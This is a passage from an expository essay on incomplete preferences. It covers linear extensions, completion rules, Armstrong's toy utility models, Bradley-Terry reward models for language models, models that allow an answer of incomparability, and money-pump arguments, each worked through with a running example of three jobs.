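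The drawback is that independence fails in unfamiliar cases. In the theory that Lederman uses for the proof, the starting die game is not as good as not playing, although each half of it is. The improved game is not as good as the regrouped one, although each half of the improved game is as good as the corresponding half of the regrouped one. Other theories reject independence to allow for risk aversion, but they usually also allow people to be risk-neutral, and risk-neutral people still satisfy the axiom. Mira is risk-neutral, so Lederman cannot use risk aversion to explain why independence fails, and remains undecided between the two principles.

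We can also keep both principles and give up Unidimensional Expectations. Lederman shows that the conflict disappears if the utility set is large enough. For example, the set might include a function that gives 1 to every job at least as good as C on both values and 0 to all others. This function gives C a 1 and the toss between A and B a 0, so the toss is no longer better. A person who values income and time linearly and is neutral about risk has already ruled out such a function, and Lederman sees no reason to call her irrational. But an analyst who knows only that she prefers more of each value to less has no grounds to exclude it. He can still recommend the left box, which does at least as well as the right one under every function that respects her two preferences. To recommend the toss over C, he has to know that the sizes of the numbers in the columns matter to her.

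Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance and give the kind of explanation Lederman wanted. They hold that a preference between gambles must rest on considerations that favour their outcomes, but need not rest on how the outcomes rank overall. In the opaque-boxes example, the left box is 8 ahead in income on heads and 6 behind on tails, while in family time it is 5 behind on heads and 7 ahead on tails. Within each value, the advantage outweighs the disadvantage, which explains the preference for the left box.

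They apply the same reasoning to a choice between two job packages. The plain package pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain package to the mystery package, even if she would not prefer it to either of the mystery package's possible outcomes if that outcome were certain. In their view, Negative Dominance gives overall rankings too much importance.

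The example is persuasive, but it assumes that a gain in one state can offset a loss of the same kind in another. A defender of Negative Dominance doubts this when the two values come in combinations that cannot be ranked. If the employer tossed a coin every year for twenty years, the employee could expect to end up near the averages, and the plain package would be clearly better. With a single toss she never receives the average, and whichever package she gets, she may not wish she had taken the plain one.

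## Complete the order by a rule and count what it adds

A careers office may have to print its jobs as a numbered list, and a program may accept only one score for each option. If nobody has settled how the values compare, somebody has to fill the gaps with a rule that uses little more than the partial order itself. Several such rules exist, and they give different results even for A, A− and B.

### A completion always exists

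Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has a linear extension. For a finite set of options, we can build one step by step. We take any unranked pair, X and Y, and put X above Y. By transitivity, we must also put everything ranked at or above X above everything ranked at or below Y. This cannot create a cycle, because Y would already have to rank at or above X, and the pair was unranked. We repeat the step until every pair is ranked. For infinite sets, the proof also needs a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that an extension exists without constructing one.

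At every step, we could just as well have put Y above X. So for any unranked pair X and Y, some linear extensions put X above Y and others put Y above X. The theorem guarantees that a completion exists, but the order gives us no reason to choose one over another.

If we start the example by putting B above A, then B must also be above A−. If we start by putting A− above B, then A must also be above B. But if we start by putting A above B, we still have to decide between B and A−. This gives the three linear extensions.

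Some partial orders contain two options that no rule based on the order alone could separate. For example, ordering sets by containment leaves {1} and {2} unranked. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 doesn't change the order, so it gives no basis for ranking one set above the other. A rule has to tie them or use other information, such as which set was typed first.

We can measure how much a completion adds in bits. The example has three linear extensions, so if they are equally likely, naming one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, none of which comes from the person's preferences. Each extension adds two comparisons. Two independent yes-or-no answers would take 2 bits, but transitivity rules out one of the four combinations, in which A− ranks above B and B above A. Ten options with no rankings have 3,628,800 linear extensions, and naming one takes about 22 bits.

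We can measure the loss in the same way. Seven partial orders fit any given linear order of three outcomes. If all seven were equally likely, someone who saw only the finished ranking would need log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, to identify the original partial order. The 1.6 bits that the completion added do not help identify it, because they came from the rule.

Linear extensions are easy to count for simple partial orders. A chain of m options plus one option unranked against all of them has m + 1 linear extensions, one for each position the extra option can take. But Brightwell and Winkler showed in 1991 that counting them for an arbitrary partial order is #P-complete. This makes the problem at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no fast exact method is known. For long lists, an analyst usually has to estimate the number by random sampling.

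### Average the positions

We could average over all the linear extensions instead of choosing one. We give an option 3 points when it comes first, 2 when it comes second and 1 when it comes last. A comes first in two extensions and second in one, so it averages 2.67. B comes first, second and last once each, so it averages 2, and A− averages 1.33. The rule ranks A above B and B above A−.

B is in the middle because it is unranked against both A and A−, and any other option unranked against both would end up there too, however good it was. Reversing the partial order swaps A and A− but otherwise leaves its structure the same. A rule that treats better and worse alike must therefore give B a place that stays the same when the ranking is reversed, and only the middle does.

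The averages also depend on which other jobs are on the list. Suppose the careers office adds jobs that are worse than A−, each worse than the last, and B is unranked against all of them.

| Options in the chain | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A− | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| One worse job added | 3.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two worse jobs added | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3 |

Adding two jobs that are worse than A− moves A− above B, although neither A− nor B has changed. If the office instead adds two jobs that are better than A, B averages 3 and A averages 2.4, so B moves above A. An employer can therefore get A− ranked above B by advertising a few much worse versions of A−.

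The shift makes sense if the person has a complete ranking that we don't know, and every possible order was equally likely before we learned anything about it. Learning that A− beats two other jobs then gives us some evidence that A− is good, and the five remaining linear extensions are still equally likely, so the average positions are reasonable estimates of her ranking. But the argument fails if somebody chose the list to favour A−, or if the gaps come from a conflict of values and there is no hidden ranking to estimate.

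There may not be a clear majority among the extensions either. In the example, A ranks above B in two of the three, and B ranks above A− in two of the three. Mathematicians conjecture that every finite partial order with a gap has a pair for which each ranking appears in at least a third of the linear extensions. Such a pair is a good one to ask the person about, because either ranking she gives rules out at least a third of the extensions. If she still cannot rank the pair, counting the extensions has not helped her rank it.

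### Centre each chain on zero

Stuart Armstrong wanted to turn a person's many partial preferences into a single utility function. *Toy model piece 1* (2019) gives a method that does not require counting extensions. It starts with outcomes that form separate chains, with no comparisons between chains. If a chain has n + 1 outcomes, numbered from k = 0 at the bottom to k = n at the top, outcome k gets a utility of 2k − n. Neighbours in a chain then differ by 2 in utility, each chain has an average utility of zero, and an outcome that is not compared with any other gets zero.

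In the example, A gets +1, A− gets −1 and B gets 0. If we add two jobs worse than A−, the chain gets +3, +1, −1 and −3 while B stays at 0, so A− again moves above B. For one chain plus a single unranked option, this formula always gives the same order as the average positions, because both put the unranked option level with the middle of the chain.

A commenter showed that a trivial preference can change the result. Suppose we replace one outcome with three versions that differ only in the position of an atom, and rank these versions by some trivial preference. This makes the chain longer, so its top outcome can move above the top of another chain. Armstrong replied that such a preference should be a separate item with a low weight. That would fix the problem, but a partial order does not contain the information needed to identify which preferences are trivial.

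Another commenter imagined one preference about life when everyone's basic needs are met, and another about life in extreme poverty. Each preference ranks its own chain of worlds, and centring both chains on zero makes the average world with basic needs met only as good as the average world in extreme poverty. Armstrong's solution was to add a third preference, for having basic needs met over extreme poverty. But somebody has to notice that this preference is missing, and the utility function doesn't reveal the gap because it assigns a number to every world either way.

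When a partial order does not consist of separate chains, Armstrong links each outcome to those directly above it and finds the utilities that minimize the sum of the squared differences across the links. He fixes the average utility at zero and the total of the differences at twice the number of links, so that a single chain still gets 2k − n. The utilities cannot reverse any of the person's rankings, but they can be equal for outcomes she ranks strictly. With 20 outcomes in suitably interlocking chains, minimizing the sum ties at least one such pair, so the result loses at least one of her rankings and is not a completion of her order.

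Armstrong soon marked this model as obsolete. In *Toy model piece #4*, from September 2019, he complains that it allows too many structures and needs a complicated procedure. He instead defines differences in utility only between outcomes in the same chain, which leaves comparisons between chains open until he combines several preferences in *Toy model piece 5*.

In this method, each preference has a weight. If someone prefers X to Y with weight w, the target is for X's utility to exceed Y's by w. The method squares the difference from this target, multiplies the square by w, and minimizes the total over all preferences. Suppose someone prefers V to W, W to X, and V to X, each with weight 1. The three utility differences cannot all be 1, so the method sets V's utility 4/3 above X's, with W's halfway between.

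This replaced a simpler method that gave an outcome half a point for every comparison it won and subtracted half a point for every comparison it lost. If V beats W and X, while W beats X and two other outcomes, V and W both get 1 point. W ties with V by winning more comparisons, although V won the only one between them, and one more win would put W ahead.

The new method avoids this, but it can still reverse a consistent ranking if the weights do not fit together. Suppose the person prefers V to W with weight 1, W to X with weight 10, and V to X with weight 1. Her order is V, W, X, but minimizing the total puts W above V by about 3.8, because the method accepts a large miss on a preference with a low weight. The method therefore produces a compromise between measured strengths, and we cannot rely on it to complete an order.

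The gaps between unconnected groups of outcomes also still have to be set. Armstrong gives every group the same average utility, so with a weight of 1 for A over A−, A gets 0.5, A− gets −0.5 and B gets 0. When a commenter asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that nothing yet distinguishes the groups. But not knowing which group is better is different from knowing that they are equally good on average.

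His imaginary sorting robot shows the difference. The robot dislikes letting an object travel along a conveyor belt and out of the room, so by common sense the object's positions should have values that fall from 0 to −4. But for one kind of object, the robot has no preference between having it on the belt or elsewhere. The method therefore centres the belt's values on zero, and the start of the belt gets +2. This gives the robot a reason to put these objects on the belt, which none of its stated preferences did.

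### Find the nearest complete ranking

We could instead look for the complete ranking that distorts the person's choices least. Fred Roberts described this approach in general terms in a RAND Corporation report, *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?* (1970), and found little work on it. Nishimura and Ok give it an exact form in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023). For each menu, meaning each set of options that a person might have to choose from, they count the options that are maximal under either the partial order or the complete ranking but not both. The sum of these counts over all menus is the distance between the partial order and the ranking.

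The table does this for the example. A menu with only one option never contributes anything, so it leaves those out.

| Menu | Maximal options in the partial order | A tied with B, both above A− | A above a tie of A− and B | A above B above A− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A− | A | A | A | A |
| A, B | A, B | A, B | A | A |
| A−, B | A−, B | B | A−, B | B |
| A, A−, B | A, B | A, B | A | A |
| Distance | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

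The other two linear extensions also have a distance of 3, so the best approximation ties A with B and puts both above A−. It differs from the partial order only when the choice is between A− and B, where it rules out A− and the person would not.

Nishimura and Ok prove that a best approximation is always a completion, although their definition allows any complete ranking. No more of its strict rankings can be turned into ties without losing one of the person's own strict rankings. We can find it by scoring each option as 2 raised to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself, and choosing the completion with the highest total. If A ties with B, each scores 2³ = 8 and A− scores 2, for a total of 18. The other completion with a tie gets 16, and each linear extension gets 14.

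The more usual distance measure, from Kemeny, Snell and Bogart, is the number of statements of the form "X is at least as good as Y" that appear in only one of the two rankings. In the example, every linear extension adds two such statements, and both completions with a tie add three, because the tie counts in both directions. The linear extensions are therefore the nearest completions by this measure, whereas they were the furthest by the other. Nishimura and Ok point out that this measure also cannot distinguish among linear extensions, because all the linear extensions of any partial order are equally near to it.

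They object to pair counting because it ignores where a disagreement occurs. If we swap the top two of five ranked options, the choice changes in the eight menus that contain both. If we swap the bottom two, it changes only in the menu that contains just those two. Pair counting gives both swaps a distance of 2, while their measure gives 16 for the top swap and 2 for the bottom one. That is a good reason to prefer their measure if we care about choices and every menu matters equally. Someone who only ever chooses between A− and B would do better with the other tie, because it reproduces that choice exactly.

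Their measure also compares only which options are maximal, so it cannot distinguish incomparable options from tied ones. An order in which no options are comparable is at distance zero from one in which all are tied. In the example, a ranking that ties all three outcomes is at distance 2 from the person's partial order, closer than any linear extension, although it discards the person's only preference. The theorem guarantees that such a ranking is never the closest, but it can be the second closest.

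The best approximation can also change with the list. Suppose we replace A− with three slightly worse versions of job A, worth (9.9, 1), (9.5, 1.5) and (9, 1.9) in income and family time. They are unranked against each other and against B. If we tie B with A, the approximation wrongly rejects these versions in menus that include B but not A, for a total distance of 12. If we tie B with the three versions instead, it wrongly rejects B in the eight menus that include both A and B, for a distance of 8. The best approximation therefore puts A alone at the top. With two worse versions, the distances are equal, and with one, tying B with A is better.

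If the options are all the combinations of two scores from 1 to m, the only best approximation ranks them by the sum of their scores. On a grid of all jobs with both scores from 1 to 10, A gets 12, B gets 11 and A− gets 10, which is the same order that the sums gave earlier as a utility function of Aumann's kind. But when the list contains only the three jobs, the best-approximation method ties A and B. Whether A ranks above B therefore depends on whether the analyst includes about a hundred jobs that nobody has offered.

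The sum is best on the full grid because the grid treats both values alike and includes every combination. This result is not evidence that one point of income is worth one point of family time. Similarly, the best approximation for containment ranks sets by their number of elements, but Nishimura and Ok do not recommend this ranking to anyone with reason to think some elements matter more than others.

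### Neutral about what?

Each of these rules treats something equally, whether linear extensions, chains or menus. The result depends on which of these we treat equally, so the rule adds something to the partial order even though equal treatment can look like it adds nothing.

The average positions and Armstrong's formula both produce the order A, B, A−. This order has probability 1/3 if the three linear extensions are equally likely, but 1/5 if we also include the two completions with ties and treat all five as equally likely.

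We could also assume that the person gives income a weight w between 0 and 1 and family time the weight 1 − w, and treat all values of w as equally likely. The thresholds are again 6/13 and 7/13, as for the chance of dry weather. B therefore has a 6/13 chance, or 46 percent, of coming first, and the order A, A−, B has the same chance. The order A, B, A− has a chance of only 1/13, or about 8 percent.

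The number of bits also changes. If the three linear extensions are equally likely, naming any of them takes 1.6 bits. With random weights, naming A, B, A− takes log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, and naming either of the others takes 1.1. By this standard, the averaging rules produce the completion that needs the most unsupported information.

Averaging over the weights themselves gives the same order, because the average weight is one half, which lies between the two thresholds. The averages put B in the middle even though it comes first or last at 12 out of 13 weights, so averaging several rankings can produce a ranking that matches hardly any of them.

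Random weights reflect how close two options are, which is an advantage over counting extensions. If we move A− closer to A, to (9.9, 1.9), the chance that B ranks between them falls below 1 percent. Counting extensions still gives 1/3, because the partial order does not record how close A− is to A. However, random weights need cardinal values on a common scale. If we triple the values in the family-time column, the partial order stays the same, but the chance that B comes first rises from 46 to 72 percent, and the order A, B, A− has a chance of about 6 percent.

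None of these chances is more neutral than the others until we say what is unknown. If the person has a settled weight that she has not told us, we can look for evidence about it, perhaps from her earlier decisions or from people in a similar position. If she has no such weight, the chances describe only the analyst's method of choosing.

One response is to keep all the completions instead of choosing one. In *Ensemble prospectism*, Kaivanto (2017) refines Hare's prospectism using the rankings that follow from all coherent completions of preferences with this "mildly sweetened" structure. But considering all the completions does not make them equally likely, so an analyst who wants to say how many support an option still has to decide how to count them.

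### Report what the rule has done

Completing the order removes the mark that records each unranked pair as unranked and adds a ranking or a tie in its place. The table shows this for two of the rules.

| Pair | The person's preference | Average position | Nearest by choices from menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A− | A above A− | A above A− | A above A− |
| A and B | Unranked | A above B (added) | Tie (added) |
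| A− and B | Unranked | B above A− (added) | B above A− (added) |

Tying A and B adds to what the person said, just as ranking them would. By the reasoning of the small-improvement test, the tie forces B above A−, a preference the person never stated. No completion can tie B with both versions of job A.

Sometimes a reader can tell from the numbers that the original order was incomplete. A complete ranking of three options gives average positions of exactly 3, 2 and 1, so anyone who knows the rule can infer from an average of 2.67 that some pair was unranked. Armstrong's formula gives 2, 0 and −2 to a single chain of three outcomes but 1, 0 and −1 to the example. But doubling the second set of utilities, which should make no difference to a utility function, makes the two cases look identical. The evidence is also lost when the careers office prints only "first, second, third".

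It is safer to write the information down. A careers office that has to publish a complete list could do this:

1. Save the person's own rankings and ties before completing them, and mark each missing comparison as a gap or as a question that nobody has asked.
2. Label every pair in the finished ranking as her own statement, a consequence of her statements, or an addition.
3. For each addition, record whether the rule chose it directly or whether it follows from another addition by transitivity.
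4. State the rule, the list of options it used, and any scales or weights.
5. Run the rule again with a few options removed and with different scales, and report which additions change.

Of the three comparisons in the completed order, one is the person's own and the average-position rule added the other two. The rule ranks B above A−, but the two tie if the list includes one more job worse than A−, and the ranking reverses if it includes two. The order of A and A− is therefore firm, but B's place depends on which other jobs are listed.

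The third step is useful when the person later makes up her mind. Suppose the office chose the extension B, A, A− by putting B above A, and the ranking of B above A− followed from that choice. If she now says that she prefers A to B, the office has to delete both additions, because the second depended on the first. She may still be unable to rank B against A−, and without the record the office would keep listing B above A− as if she had said so.

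For a finite list, such a record takes little space. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, so marking whether each comparison was added takes 1,225 bits, or about 150 bytes. The additional labels take somewhat more. For lotteries, the office would have to store a utility set instead. In either case, information is lost because someone discards the record. A program that needs a single score per option can use the scores while the record stays in a separate file.

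Sometimes a shorter record is enough, consisting of one number for each option and a threshold. Roberts describes a model in which a person prefers one option to another only if the first option's number exceeds the second's by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, we can give 1.5 to A, 0.75 to B and 0 to A−. A's number exceeds A−'s by more than the threshold, and B's is within the threshold of both, so these numbers and the threshold preserve the whole partial order. Roberts considers this fairer than a description that "imposes a preference when there really is none".

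The method fails if we add B−, the slightly worse version of job B. A must beat A− by more than 1, and B must beat B− by more than 1, so the two differences add up to more than 2. But A must also be within 1 of B−, and B within 1 of A−, which limits the same total to 2. No four numbers meet all these conditions, so the office has to go back to marking the pairs or keep both columns.

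## Fit one score to forced choices

A careers office that prints a numbered list knows it has filled the gaps by a rule, but a program can complete an order without anyone choosing a rule. The program collects people's answers to forced choices, gives each option a score, and adjusts the scores until they predict the answers as well as possible. The scores then rank every pair, including pairs the people could not rank.

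The usual model comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. The chance that someone chooses x over y depends only on the difference between their scores, s(x) and s(y):

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

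Statisticians use the model for head-to-head contests such as chess, and analysts use it to rank chatbots. It is also the most common way to train reward models for language models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, a program that scores replies, learns from their picks, and developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this procedure generally makes people state a preference, with no way to report that two replies are incomparable.

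### What happens to an unranked pair

Suppose A, A− and B are three replies. A is thorough but long, B is short but leaves something out, and A− is A with a small mistake. Someone compares each pair equally often. She chooses A over A− 95 percent of the time and chooses A− by accident the other 5 percent. She cannot rank B against either of them, but she has to answer, so she chooses on impulse and ends up with B half the time.

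Only differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to 0. By symmetry, A then scores d and A− scores −d. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For A this means σ(2d) + σ(d) = 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, where σ is the logistic function, so d is about 0.66.

| Pair | Her choices | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over A− | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 66% |
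| B over A− | 50% | 66% |

Her answers follow the pattern of the small-improvement test, which no single score for each option can reproduce. The two even splits require all three replies to have equal scores, but the 95 percent preference requires two of those scores to differ by 2.94. The model therefore weakens the one preference she has and adds two that she doesn't have. More answers would not help, because we have already assumed that we know her percentages exactly.

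An analyst who compared the predictions with the answers would notice the poor fit. But people usually compare only a small share of the possible pairs. If the respondent had never compared B with A−, the model could fit the other two pairs perfectly by giving A and B the same score. It would then predict that she chooses B over A− 95 percent of the time, and there would be no answers to check that prediction against.

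Later training can enlarge the added differences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized case in which training multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(strength × score). If the language model was equally likely to write A and B before this training, a score difference of 0.66 makes A about twice as likely as B at a strength of 1, and about 27 times as likely at a strength of 5. Many developers also replace the answers for each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the scores, so a 51 to 49 split counts as much as a unanimous one.

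### Contexts that the model does not receive

The scores rank the options by average win rate, here 72.5 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 27.5 percent for A−, because an option's predicted wins rise with its score and must match its actual wins. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

The fitted score can move A− above B when somebody adds worse options to the list, as can the average positions that the careers office could use. This matters in practice for language models because a set of sampled replies often contains many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but somebody then has to decide which replies count as similar.

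Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard fit combines hidden contexts by Borda count. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model, such as who is answering or which of several aims that person has in mind.

Suppose the two columns of the example are hidden contexts: she thinks of column 1 half the time and column 2 the other half, and always picks the reply with the higher value. She then chooses A over A− every time and chooses B half the time against either one, almost exactly as if she were picking on impulse. Averaging her two columns gives the same order as the Borda count. Tripling column 2 would put B first in the averages but would not change any of her choices. So nobody can tell from these choices alone which order of averages is correct, and Siththaranjan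 and colleagues prove that in general even unlimited comparisons do not settle it. The fit does give the order of the averages when the hidden context acts like ordinary random error, independent and with the same distribution for every option.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80 percent of customers and 10 to the other 20 percent. Its average value is 1.2, but customers prefer answers that include it in only 20 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

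As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of possible scores for each reply. They tested this on data in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Ranking replies by the low end of their score distributions reduced that share to 13 percent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

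A wide distribution for B and narrow ones for A and A− would also reproduce the example's 95, 50 and 50 percent almost exactly. But this would not work if we added B−, a slightly worse version of B, because width is a property of a single reply, while a gap is a relation between two. Suppose she chooses B over B− 95 percent of the time and picks on impulse in the four pairs that match A or A− with B or B−. Independent normal distributions that fit both clear preferences must predict about 88 percent or more for at least one of those four pairs.

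Other researchers have since proposed separate scores for different groups or contexts. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, combines several sets of weights according to observable characteristics. This helps when people disagree because they come from different places, but it helps less when one person is torn between options in a single context.

A more basic failure is that a reward model can reverse a ranking on which everyone agrees. This never happens if every reply has its own free score. In practice the scores share parameters, so that the model can score replies nobody has compared, and fitting many other pairs can reverse the order of one pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports earlier proofs that the best-fitting linear reward model can score b above a even though everyone chose a over b. Such a model loses even the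 preferences that a completion would keep. Reweighting the comparisons can prevent this, according to work cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, replaces the single score with a mixture of replies that people choose at least as often as any alternative. In the three-reply example, every mixture of her maximal options, A and B, qualifies, and no mixture that includes A− does. But if she happened to choose B 51 percent of the time against each of the others, only B would qualify, so the method can treat a chance difference in her choices as a preference.

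### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities, each with a weight and its own complete ranking of the options. To compare two options, she adds up the weighted evidence for each. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, she is indifferent. If the sum is large enough but the difference between the totals is too small a share of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

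Suppose the two columns are priorities, each with a weight of one half. A is 7 ahead of B in column 1 and 6 behind in column 2, so the evidence is 3.5 for A and 3 for B. The difference of 0.5 is about 8 percent of the sum. If she needs a difference of at least 25 percent of the sum to decide, A and B are in conflict, and so are A− and B. All the evidence between A and A− favours A, so she prefers A unless she finds the improvement too small to matter.

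Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case where both thresholds are zero and what each priority recommends in one case does not depend on what happens in others. Only the difference of 0.5 then affects her answer. A choice between strong opposing considerations looks the same as one between two nearly equal options, and the models represent indecision as noise between two decisive answers.

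The second condition fails for someone who wants fair shares. Suppose two goods each have to go to one of two people. She would give the first good to whoever does not get the second, but she cannot express this when asked about the first good alone. If one of the people is a relative she slightly favours, a program that learns only from such questions will detect only the favouritism and give the relative both goods, however many questions it asks.

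Flanigan and Si also reviewed interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found that 18 people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, and that 8 showed them in at least two of the choices.

They then simulated such people having to choose between candidates with five features, and used a program that assumed the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the feature weights. With both thresholds at 0.25, the error in the estimated weights was 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible. The table shows how much utility the program's decisions lost, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices.

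| How people answered when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The single score therefore chose well in most cases, even though it described the person's priorities poorly and sometimes made a large mistake.

When the simulated people could report indecision, the program learned much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, its total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A program that used forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its model had the right kind of noise. A program that discarded undecided answers, a common practice, had an error of 0.34. Whether people distinguished indifference from conflict made almost no difference.

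A report of indecision is informative because it limits the weight she gives column 1 from both sides. If she reports a conflict and her threshold is 25 percent, that weight is between 34 and 59 percent. If she chooses A over B and we take this at face value, we learn only that it is more than 46 percent.

These savings may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported indecision accurately apart from some noise, whereas real people may claim indecision to save effort. The program also chose questions for their expected information, and Flanigan and Si warn that the gain might be smaller with random questions. At the most extreme level of indecision, forced choices did better, but this result assumes that people still resolve every conflict with unbiased noise.

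A more basic limit is that the simulated people have exact weights even when they are conflicted, and the program uses their reports to find those weights. For someone who has never settled how much thoroughness matters compared with brevity, it would estimate a weight that doesn't exist. Flanigan and Si do not claim that the option with the highest weighted total is the one the person most prefers.

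### When "incomparable" is one of the answers

Extensions of Bradley-Terry have allowed ties since the 1960s. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that in the two best-known versions, a tie becomes more likely as the scores get closer. This suits indifference, but someone who is torn may have strong reasons for each option. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded answers such as "slightly better", which have the same limitation because they record how strong a preference is, but not that the person lacks one.

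*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) instead starts from a partial order and builds a utility set for it. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so the paper gives a faster method. This method uses as many functions as there are options in the largest group with no ranked pairs (two in the example), which may be more than necessary.

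That method needs the partial order to begin with. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from noisy answers. People can prefer either option, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable. The model gives each answer a number and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that number. The number for preferring the first option is half the sum of the differences in utility between it and the second, and the number for preferring the second is the negative of that. The number for equivalence is a constant, and the number for incomparability grows with the spread of the differences.

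The same two columns predict that she will find A and B incomparable but prefer A to A−. Between A and B, the differences are 7 and −6. The model assigns 0.5 to preferring A, −0.5 to preferring B, and about 9.2 to incomparability if we set its sensitivity to conflict to 1 and its constants close to zero. The predicted chance that she calls them incomparable is then over 99.9 percent. Between A and A−, both differences are 1 and have no spread, so the most likely answer is that she prefers A.

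This model is harder to fit than Bradley-Terry, which has a convex loss, so a standard optimizer cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for large and small differences can have a convex loss for all four answers. The developer must also know the number of objectives in advance. With two objectives, the developer can recover them from the answers, except for which is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same answers, so the model can show that a person's objectives conflict without identifying them. The paper illustrates the method in a small grid world, so we don't yet know how well it works with answers from people.

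### The case for one score

Choosing the better of two replies is a simple task, and the answers fit a simple model. A small penalty on large scores ensures that exactly one set of scores is best. The reward model can then score replies that nobody has compared, and the language model has a single quantity to maximize. With several objectives, there is usually no single best behaviour, only a set of behaviours where improving on one objective means doing worse on another, and somebody still has to choose among them. Drago, Mussi and Metelli grant that numerical rewards are less expressive but make the best course of action much easier to compute.

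A chatbot also has to reply. If a person would accept either A or B, sending A every time does little harm, as long as she never gets A−. Halpern and colleagues note that single scores have worked well on tasks where people largely agree. The average losses in Flanigan and Si's simulations were small, which supports using single scores for routine decisions.

The argument is weaker when someone reads the scores as a record of what people want. A difference of 0.66 may mean that one person has a mild preference, that two thirds of a group disagree with the rest, or that nobody could rank the pair. The advantages of a single score don't require forced choices. A developer can let people say they cannot decide, keep those answers, and still fit one score. In the simulations, a program that used such answers usually estimated the weights behind the score more accurately.

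## Leave gaps open through a series of choices

The rule "choose any maximal option" lets someone who prefers neither A nor B to the other take either one, so she doesn't need to complete her preference order to make a single choice between them. But she will make other choices later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one seems to suit her concerns.

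### Permitted to lose, but not bound to

Suppose she has job A, which scores 10 for income and 2 for family time, and may swap it for B, which scores 3 and 8. She cannot rank them, so the rule lets her swap. She may then swap B for A−, which scores 9 and 1. She cannot rank these either, so the rule lets her swap again. She now has A−, which she finds worse than A. If she pays a small fee to exchange A− for A, someone can take her through the same swaps again and collect another fee.

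This is the money pump for incomplete preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. But the pump is weaker against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. If a person prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, each swap gives her something she prefers, and she can refuse only by acting against her preferences. If her preferences have a gap instead, she can refuse either swap without acting against them. If she decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, she ends up with A− one time in four.

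Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, distinguishes between the choices a person's preferences permit, those they require and those she actually makes. Her preferences permit the swaps that lead from A to A−, but don't require them. A defender of completeness can still object that a good rule should not permit a sure loss. The rule permits this loss because it depends only on the options available at each step, and A is no longer available at the second step.

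One remedy is for her to refuse every swap unless she prefers the new option, much like the inertia in Bewley's theory. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) argues that rational choice with incomplete preferences can explain why people tend to keep what they have. This policy keeps her from moving to a worse option, but she can miss an improvement. Suppose she starts with A− and can swap it for B, then B for A. She refuses B because she doesn't prefer it to A−, so she never gets A, which she does prefer to A−.

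### A contract to complete the order

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) build a general argument on missed gains of this kind. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps need not do anything wrong, and that we can think of it as a committee whose members each have a veto. He now thinks such a committee would do better to commit in advance to a more complete order.

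In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it to the one they have.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

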